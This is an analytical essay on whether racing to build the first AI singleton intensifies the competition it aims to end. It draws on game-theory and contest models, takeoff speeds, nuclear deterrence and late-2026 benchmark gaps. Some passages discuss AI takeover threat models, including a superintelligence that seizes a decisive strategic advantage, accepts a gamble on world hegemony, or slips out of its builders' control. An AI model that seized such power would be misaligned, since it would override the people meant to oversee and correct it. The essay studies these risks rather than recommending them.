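# Whether racing to build the first singleton worsens the competition it is meant to end

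## What a singleton is and why someone would want to build the first one

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word in this sense. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence hope for a singleton because it could end arms races and other destructive competition. Some also expect that the first group to build a sufficiently powerful AI could establish one. If they are right, the first to build it could control the world, which gives every competitor a reason to hurry, spend less on safety and obstruct its rivals. The hope of ending competition may therefore make it worse while the race lasts.

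### One agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom says a singleton's decision-making agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government that ruled the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

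The definition leaves nearly everything else open. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship, or a friendly machine so powerful that nothing else could thwart its plans. Bostrom also counts some stranger cases. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have accepted the code and can check on one another, outsiders will benefit from joining. If the code prescribes enough to coordinate the whole of society, that society is a singleton without a ruler. A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform or meddlesome. A machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and remain almost undetectable in daily life.

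A singleton can be good, bad or neutral, and Bostrom acknowledges the dangers of a bad one. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system today, other states overtake it, some of its people leave, and happier neighbours give its reformers a model. A world under one agency would have no such neighbours, and if surveillance and related technologies allowed that agency to suppress every internal challenge, its mistakes could be permanent.

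### Why independent powers may fail to restrain themselves

According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but together they produce a result none of them wanted. His first example is arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the parties may be unable to stop by themselves. Two powers each decide whether to race for a new weapon or hold back. Each cell below gives the payoff to the power on the left, then the payoff to the power along the top.

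| | Restrain | Race |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **Race** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing yields 12 instead of 10 if the other power restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the other power races. Racing is better in either case, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 10 if both had held back. Promising to hold back does not help, because each side gains by breaking the promise. An agency above them both could help if it reliably took 5 points from anyone who raced. Racing would then yield 7 instead of 10 against a restrained rival and −4 instead of 0 against a racing one, so restraint would be better in either case.

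Using up shared resources has the same structure, but with more players. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which colonists spreading through space compete for speed and burn up the "cosmic commons" on the way, unless a singleton prevents it. Bostrom also warns that evolutionary competition could push a population towards a way of life nobody would choose, and that a single state or small elite could gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources.

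This argument gives good reason to think that a singleton could solve these problems, but not that it would make the world better. A world dictatorship could end arms races and still leave everyone worse off, which is why Bostrom limits his case to a singleton "of a good type". He also says only that such problems *may* be unsolvable without one. States have sometimes limited their arms by treaty with no authority above them, so a singleton's advantage over less drastic remedies depends on how often those remedies would fail.

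### How the first superintelligence comes in

In 2005 AI was one of several routes to a singleton, alongside molecular nanotechnology and the slow growth of international institutions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) focused on AI. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. This goes well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. He supposes that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination, and could then form a singleton.

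*Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, separates the question of whether a project will gain a decisive advantage from the question of whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage this way, partly because people are averse to risk. In the discussion under Grace's summary, a reader called Larks applied this to the years when only the United States had atomic bombs. The American government would probably have declined an even chance of global hegemony or destruction, but a machine that had no aversion to risk and took the whole future into account might have accepted it.

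Many later writers skip the distinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three camps. Adherents of what it calls the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming superiority and to be able to halt all other AI programmes, by threat or by force. On this view, building superintelligence first is almost the same as ending the competition. A blog essay, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), describes the strategy that follows. A developer races to build the first AI that can improve itself, hopes that it improves fast enough to cripple rivals who are only slightly behind, and gives up safety only as far as winning requires. According to the essay, this is largely what the leading Western laboratories say they are doing, along with trying to slow the race where possible.

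### The paradox, premise by premise

Put together, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Competition among independent powers over dangerous technology is itself dangerous. (Empirical.)
2. A singleton would end that competition. (True mostly by definition.)
3. The first superintelligence may give its builder a decisive strategic advantage, and with it the means to create a singleton. (Empirical, and disputed.)
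4. So being first is worth almost anything. (A value judgement that also rests on empirical assumptions.)
5. So competition to be first grows, and the danger grows with it. (Empirical: a prediction about behaviour.)

Bostrom's definition almost directly implies that a singleton would end the competition, because a singleton can prevent threats such as a rival project close to superintelligence. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the leading project would gain the decisive advantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose dissent Grace printed beside her summary, points out that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a well-resourced state could steal the leader's model.

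The claim that being first is "worth almost anything" assumes that the builder can control what it has built and regards its own singleton as far better than a rival's. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" expect AI to become as powerful as the dominance camp does, but they expect humanity to lose control of it, so in their view the winner of the race would only be the first to lose control. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone overwhelming military power, in which case a company that came second would lose some sales. The argument for racing therefore depends on what first place is assumed to be worth. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could instead lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

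The final step, from a great prize to fiercer competition, is the most intuitive. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a formal model on it in *Racing to the precipice*, in which teams that expect the first AI to be transformative have reason to skimp on safety to finish first. But this step depends on what competitors believe. If they wrongly think the winner will rule the world, they will race just as hard and bear all the dangers of the race, without a singleton at the end to stop the competition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, therefore see danger in the mere possibility of such a victory, which they think could set off an intense arms race. They quote President Trump's version of the belief: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

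### A singleton won and a singleton agreed

The paradox applies when rivals compete to build the singleton first. A singleton-seeking strategy, meaning any plan to end competition by creating a singleton, can also work by agreement, in which case there is no race to be first. Bostrom imagined that support for a singleton might grow slowly as coordination problems became harder to ignore, or quickly after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at even a limited world government, both came out of world wars.

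His own argument does not fit easily with the race. He wants a singleton partly to prevent a single actor from seizing a decisive technological lead, but he concedes that such an actor might form a singleton itself. He suggests that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more equally. He also warns of the harm and risks when one nation tries to create a singleton by force while its opponents still have significant power, though he adds that trying to prevent one can be harmful and risky too. The coordination argument therefore supports having a good singleton, but it supports racing for one only if the race is the likeliest way to get it.

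Some plans combine a race with an agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States compete fiercely and then, from a position of strength, oversee an international safety regime. This plan creates the same incentives as a race, because the agreement comes only after one side is far enough ahead to set its terms, and the other side has a strong reason to prevent that. Whether rivals could agree before anyone is ahead, for instance on a joint project, is a separate question.

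### Ambition and fear

A competitor may race because it wants to rule or because it fears that someone else will. Its effort looks much the same from outside in either case, but how likely it is to hold back depends on its motive.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. A competitor that accelerates while the others hold back may capture the entire market, and one that holds back while the others accelerate risks elimination. The first case gives competitors a reason to race out of ambition and the second out of fear, and both are needed to conclude that racing is best whatever the others do.

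Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject the half about ambition where states and superintelligence are concerned. A race, they argue, could bring on a war between great powers, end in loss of control of the AI, or give the few people in charge of it enough power to overthrow democracy at home. A state should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence to building it alone. The resulting game is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. With their numbers, and the payoff of the power on the left always given first, it looks like this:

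| | Restrain | Race |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only difference from the prisoner's dilemma above is that racing against a restrained rival yields 2 instead of 12. This makes mutual restraint stable, since neither side gains by breaking it. Mutual racing is also stable, because a power that holds back alone gets 0 instead of 1. Each side's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint yields 10*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9.

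The same calculation shows how ambition and fear differ. Ambition raises the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 9 instead of 2, a power must be more than 50 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. If the payoff is above 10, no amount of confidence is enough, because the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Fear lowers the payoff for being the only one to hold back. If living under a rival's singleton counts as −100 instead of 0, with everything else as in the table, the required confidence rises to about 93 percent, but mutual restraint remains stable if the two sides can reach it. Inspections or other proof of restraint could in principle reassure frightened rivals, whereas rivals who each want to rule would use the other's restraint to get ahead.

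Most public arguments for racing appeal to fear. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Katzke and Futerman give an example of how such fear could lead a state that has no wish to dominate anyone to build a superintelligence it might lose control of. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it is about to build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. The 20 percent is partly a guess about China's fears, which depend in part on what China expects the United States to do.

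Fear can also keep a trailing competitor in a race it expects to lose. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* explains that the closer the followers are, the less time the leader has to turn its advantage into domination. So it makes sense for someone who dreads any singleton to race just to deny the leader that time.

One side's defence may be hard to distinguish from an attempt to dominate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Katzke and Futerman say such statements give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to reach superintelligence first yet, but they warn that it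 may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

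## How a winner-takes-all prize increases effort, and whether the prize is real

How hard a competitor races depends on V, the gap between the value of winning and the value of losing. If the runner-up also does well, finishing first justifies only a little extra effort. A competitor will work much harder if the loser gets nothing or has to live under the winner's rule. A race to create a singleton would make V about as large as it can be.

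### What each rival spends

Economists study this with a contest model that goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and nobody gets its money back. Suppose one rival spends *x* and all the others together spend *Y*. Its average result is the value of losing, plus V × *x*/(*x* + *Y*), minus *x*. One more unit of spending raises its chance of winning by *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)², so it keeps spending until V × *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² has fallen to 1, the cost of that unit. With *n* equal rivals, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and each spends

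V(*n* − 1)/*n*².

For two rivals, this is a quarter of V. In the table, winning is always worth 100 and only the value of losing changes.

| Value of losing | Gap V | Each of two rivals spends | Average result for each of the two | Each of three rivals spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 70 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 22.2 |
| −50 | 150 | 37.5 | −12.5 | 33.3 |

Two rivals spend almost four times as much in the last row as in the first, although the winner gains no more. Their spending also cancels out, because equal rivals in the last row have an even chance whether each spends 37.5 or nothing. They would do better to draw lots, which would leave each with 25 on average. But if only one of them stops spending, it is sure to lose and ends up with −50. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman include this dread of a rival's victory in their own model and call it "enmity".

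A third rival reduces everyone's chance of winning, so each spends a little less. Total spending still rises, from 50 to 66.7 when the prize V is 100, and each rival's average gain after spending falls from 25 to 11.1.

The figures in the table depend on how reliably the bigger spender wins. If the bigger spender always won, two rivals would each spend half of V on average, twice as much as in the table. For a given prize, rivals spend the most when they are evenly matched. If one rival's money buys three times as much progress as the other's, both spend 18.75 instead of 25 when V is 100, because the laggard has less hope of winning and so poses less of a threat to the frontrunner.

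### Patent races and moving too early

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) applies similar reasoning to research. In his model, each firm commits a sum of money at the start, and the first to make the breakthrough takes the whole reward. A larger sum tends to bring the breakthrough sooner, though luck plays a part. Each firm again invests less as the number of rivals grows, but the breakthrough comes earlier because more firms are trying. Loury also found that each firm invests more than would be best for society, because it ignores that its success makes the others' work worthless.

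In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption by letting firms pay for research as they went and stop once somebody had won, instead of committing all the money at the start. With that change, an extra rival makes each firm work harder. AI developers spend in both ways, since they commit money to data centres years ahead but pay their researchers month by month. It is therefore unclear from theory whether a new AI company makes each existing one spend more, though in all these models more competitors bring the breakthrough closer.

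Rivals may also launch something before it is ready, which economists call pre-emption. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed it in 1985 for two firms that must each decide when to adopt a new technology. In a simplified example, waiting improves a product, so launching it first is worth 10 in year 1, 20 in year 2 and so on up to 100 in year 10. Both firms would like to launch in year 10. But each would rather launch slightly sooner than come second, and each knows the other thinks the same way, so the launch date moves earlier until launching first is worth no more than coming second. The first launch then comes in year 6 if second place is worth 60, and immediately if it is worth nothing.

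The threat of pre-emption removes the advantage that both firms sought. Fudenberg and Tirole found an exception: if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt the technology late.

A competitor that falls behind may also give up. In a 1983 paper with Richard Gilbert and Joseph Stiglitz, Fudenberg and Tirole showed that even a small lead can cause a rival to drop out of a patent race if the rival has no way to leap ahead. A rival that might overtake the leader in one jump has reason to stay in. AI research probably resembles the second case, because a new training method can make up for a late start.

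### A lead in time and a lead in power

The real size of V depends on what a lead in AI would bring. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that this depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or longer. In a fast takeoff, one project would probably finish before the next had begun, so a lead of a few months could give the leader time to stop its rivals and form a singleton. In a slow takeoff, several projects would advance side by side. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

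The same lead in time can mean very different leads in ability. Suppose the follower is three months behind the leader on the same path. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times.

Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. He describes the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. *Superintelligence 6*, another instalment of Grace's reading guide, explains that the effort would grow faster after a "crossover" point, when the AI did much of the work and each improvement made it better at finding the next. Bostrom also expects the difficulty to fall. Grace calls this one of the book's most controversial arguments and does not think it holds. In the discussion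 of the next chapter, she noted that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

The technology has also changed since Bostrom wrote. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first essay in a series, notes that some early writers imagined hand-programmed systems that could rewrite themselves within hours. Today's large language models need lengthy training, so the essay predicts that they will take months or years to become strongly superintelligent. It calls this a slow takeoff, though by Bostrom's definitions it is moderate. At this pace, several projects might take off together without any gaining a massive lead.

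Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for superintelligence to provide a decisive military advantage. It would have to increase military power suddenly, because gradual progress would give other states time to build their own systems or to interfere. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. If AGI instead strengthened a country by spreading through its economy, they write, the country that developed it first might not benefit most. They assume both conditions are met, without arguing that they will be, to show that a race would be a mistake even then.

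### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts the second condition in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. A country that used AI to become vastly richer still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent unless it could destroy all of the opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike or defend against them almost perfectly.

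A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Fearon doubts that any intelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success, since the plan would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. Even if each of 1,000 independent steps had a 99.9 percent chance of success, all of them would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. Backup systems would improve those odds, but decoys would worsen them. A cyberattack on the enemy's command systems might partly disarm it, though Fearon expects the effects to be temporary and thinks states could isolate these systems more strictly from outside networks.

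Missile defence faces similar problems. An opponent could use missiles that change course at random, release decoys to overwhelm the defence, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the country beforehand. Russia has already begun work on a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. Fearon grants that an AI that could control people's minds would defeat all these countermeasures, but considers such an AI fanciful.

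His argument is persuasive about the conquest of a state with well-protected nuclear forces, but less conclusive about a singleton. Some of the countermeasures would take years to build, and a very fast takeoff might not leave enough time. More importantly, a frontrunner could prevent threats to its supremacy without conquering anyone. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines a decisive advantage as the ability, and the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. If sabotage kept ruining a nuclear power's AI projects, that state would have to decide whether the projects were worth the risk of nuclear war. Fearon compares such confrontations to auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk prevails. A state that believed its survival was at stake might accept a very high risk. Companies and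 states without nuclear weapons could not threaten nuclear war at all, so for them the gap between winning and losing may be wider.

A state can hold a lead of several years in the most powerful weapon of its day without ruling the world. The United States did so after 1945, when only it had atomic bombs and a practical way to deliver them. Some American hawks wanted to attack the Soviet Union during this period, but President Eisenhower objected that "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Participants in the discussion under Grace's summary disagreed about whether such an attack would have worked. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. Another cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples of a few hundred men with better technology defeating millions,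 but others replied that disease and local allies were responsible for much of the Spanish success.

### Whether a frontrunner could stay ahead

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly dispute Katzke and Futerman's first condition, a sudden leap. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Advocates of racing seem to assume that some level lets its owner dominate everyone at the level below. But dominating a rival at level 15 may take a system at level 30, and a rival at level 29 could defend itself against that system. In that case, the winner would need to be far ahead of its rivals, not just first, to dominate them.

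Such a lead may be hard to build. If each increase in computing power and data brings less improvement than the last, advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it. Followers can also train their systems on the answers of the leader's model (distillation) or steal the model. Observers generally place AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means protection against the best-resourced states. A follower could also sabotage the leader, or even attack it. The two philosophers acknowledge that none of this is conclusive. For instance, AI might make its owners' computers much harder to break into.

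The need to manufacture weapons and train armies to use them could also slow the frontrunner. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs production lines and an army that has learned to use it, and that both involve thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests. He thinks the country that best reorganises its arms industry may gain more than the one with the best AI.

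A private company faces even greater obstacles. Christiano observed in the discussion under Grace's summary that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to seize such a company's assets than to let it take over. But he allowed that a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent if AI research suddenly went from a small part of the economy to nearly all of its value.

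Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI developed without a sudden leap, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He summarised the opposing view as the claim that one project could hardly out-invent the rest of the world, and that coalitions would form against any frontrunner. A few months later he found that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", and he offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

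Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their doubts about the prize as a change in payoffs. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Because a decisive advantage may never come, they lower the value of racing alone to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their table, a competitor still never does worse by racing than by showing restraint. The two choices are worth the same against a restrained rival, and racing is worth more against a racing one, by 1 to 0. Doubts about the prize can therefore weaken the case for racing, but they would reverse it only if they lowered the value of racing alone below 3.

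### How close the competitors are in late 2026

No developer has a large lead in published test scores. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53.

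Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how long a lead lasts, because they show when an ability that only one company sold becomes available to everybody. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days these models took to match earlier scores of the best closed models. On 3 December, Kimi, an open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

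Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months for 2026 on its own index of general ability. In cybersecurity, which matters more for military power, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, more than half a year behind. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not.

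Followers have been catching up for years, but the best models keep improving. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* records that an open model first matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 roughly matched the newer GPT-4o that December. In October 2026, Kimi was three points from the top. By 4 December, however, it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

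A lag of three to ten months is short by the standards of military technology, and it makes lasting commercial dominance look doubtful. If customers can soon get nearly the same product for much less, coming second is a smaller loss, and V shrinks. But the scores cover only released models, so a developer that kept its best system private could be further ahead than the scores show. A short lag can also intensify the race among competitors who still believe in a great prize, because rivals in the contest model put in the most effort when they are evenly matched.

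### When AI does the research

Today's gaps may not predict later ones well if AI takes over AI research. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this may already be visible because AI engineering now relies so much on coding agents. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of those who responded thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

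Whether this widens a lead depends largely on who gets the faster researchers. Suppose a company three months ahead builds an AI that makes its research 12 times faster. If it keeps the AI to itself, its rival needs three months to reach the same point, and in that time the leader does 36 months of work at the old pace. If the rival can rent or copy an equally good AI immediately, it makes up its three months of work in about a week. The leader also advances during that week, so the gap stays at three months of work at the old pace. Secrecy, theft and open-weight releases may therefore matter more as AI improves.

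Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models the wider economy. Two competing blocs differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. Using AI generates experience that improves it, and the profits pay for more hardware. These effects can widen the gap between the blocs, while imitation narrows it. As a simplified example, suppose the gap is a single number. A 10 percent gap that shrinks by a fifth every year is about 1 percent after a decade, while one that grows by a fifth every year exceeds 60 percent.

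In some of Sytsma's thousands of simulations, which used widely varying assumptions, the follower caught up. In others, even a modest lead grew into extreme economic dominance. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly and repeatedly improves itself, was enough to produce dominance, but reinvestment could also produce it. This weakens the argument that a slow takeoff would make first place harmless. However, the model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that its owners never lose control of it. It also covers only economic power, which, according to Fearon, would not let the leader overrun a nuclear-armed rival.

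The assumption that the winner will control its AI matters even more in an intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive advantage requires somebody to stay in charge of the AI, which is harder when the AI improves very rapidly. The winner is thus most likely to lose control of the AI under the same conditions that are most likely to produce an overwhelming lead.

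### Racing for a prize that may not exist

Rivals base their effort on what they believe V to be. Suppose losing is actually worth 60, as in the first row of the table, but both rivals believe it is worth −50. Each then exerts 37.5 units of effort instead of 10, and their average result is 42.5 instead of the 70 they would have had if they had known the truth.

A mistaken belief on one side can be enough to intensify the race. Suppose one rival thinks the gap between winning and losing is 150 and the other correctly thinks it is 40. In the contest model, the believer spends about 25 and the sceptic about 6.6. The sceptic even cuts back slightly, since it has little hope of outspending the believer, but it will do so only while it regards the believer's victory as harmless. A rival that expects the winner to rule the world may well try to rule it, and once the sceptic takes that possibility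 seriously, losing looks worse to it too. If it comes to share the believer's estimate, both spend 37.5.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a similar process among states. A country that races may convince its opponent that it must also race to avoid domination, which could make the idea of a race self-fulfilling. Writing in 2025, they did not think a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers gave their models away. Moonshot's release of Kimi's weights likewise suggests that it was not counting on exclusive control of the technology, though a company that is behind may also have commercial reasons to release its weights.

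The belief has nevertheless spread in Washington. Situational Awareness predicts that superintelligence will bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, many people in technology and government read Situational Awareness, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan likewise describes a race for "global dominance". In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close it is or what it would actually do. A leader who expects a rival to become invincible might consider a preventive attack.

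Evidence may be slow to correct such beliefs. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. The small gaps between competitors in late 2026 don't settle the question either, because someone who expects a sudden leap would expect competitors to be close together until it happens.

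## How competition for first place reduces safety work

A developer under pressure to finish first can work harder or skip precautions. The contest models above deal only with effort. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled how far rivals would cut safety. They released the model as a technical report in 2013, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

### The model

Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everybody.

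A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore V, the difference in value between winning and losing, divided by the difference in value between winning and disaster.

Capability and safety are measured in the same unit, which is easiest to picture as time. If complete safety would delay a project by five months, and one team would finish a month before its rival when neither takes precautions, that team's lead is one month out of five, or 0.2.

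Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They suggest that teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the frontrunner has a lead of *D*. If the frontrunner chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − *D* to the laggard, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the frontrunner win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore gains by undercutting when

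*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > *D*/*e*.

So the frontrunner can choose a safety level of up to *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1, and still win. It has no reason to choose less. Armstrong and colleagues give this rule, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a special case of a more general model.

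With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, a frontrunner that chose a safety level of 0.6 would lose. The laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the frontrunner win. If the frontrunner chooses 0.4, the laggard gets 0.2 by letting it win and slightly less by undercutting it, so the laggard lets it win. The table shows the outcome for a lead of 0.2 at three levels of enmity.

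| Enmity | Frontrunner's safety | Chance of disaster | Value to frontrunner | Value to laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |

The frontrunner wins in every row, as it would if both teams were completely safe. At an enmity of 0.5, complete safety would be worth 1 to the frontrunner and 0.5 to the laggard, so cutting corners leaves both worse off without changing which team wins.

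Much of the added risk comes at moderate enmity. Raising enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 60 percentage points to the risk of disaster, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 20. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but even a trailing team with that preference could not push the risk above 80 percent here. If it took no precautions, the frontrunner's lead of 0.2 would still let the frontrunner keep a safety level of 0.2 and win.

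### How the hope of a singleton raises enmity

Enmity can be high for two reasons, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The competitors may already be bitter rivals. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks to build the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain. Or the technology may give the winner so much power that losing is dangerous. Even bitter rivals would probably not take many risks to be first with a new fighter jet, since coming second would be only slightly worse.

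A race to build the first singleton raises enmity because the loser expects permanent subordination. Rendall and colleagues think officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a chance of 10% or more of losing control of their AI.

How much enmity rises depends on how bad the competitors think a disaster would be. Suppose winning is worth 100 and living under a rival's singleton is worth −50. If a disaster is also worth −50, enmity is 1. If a disaster means human extinction and is worth −1,000, enmity is 150/1,100, or about 0.14, and a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 can choose complete safety. The prospect of a singleton therefore makes the race much more dangerous only if competitors think living under a rival's would be nearly as bad as a disaster, or doubt that a disaster would be as bad as extinction.

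Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity toward its rivals, but the calculation above uses only the laggard's. The more the laggard dreads the frontrunner's victory, the fewer precautions the frontrunner can take. Announcing that it intends to dominate the world therefore reduces the frontrunner's room for safety work, while convincing the laggard that defeat would be tolerable increases it.

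### Skill and the number of teams

In a real race nobody chooses the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore average the risk over all the capabilities that chance might hand out, and they do so for three levels of information. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability µ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
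|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk falls when skill matters more than risk-taking. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point at most. When µ, which reflects how much skill matters, is 1, two teams' skill levels differ by 0.33 points on average, so one point is usually enough to change the winner. When µ is 2, the average gap is 0.67, and dropping precautions is less likely to change the winner. When µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters and teams take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring research approaches that offer little reward for taking risks.

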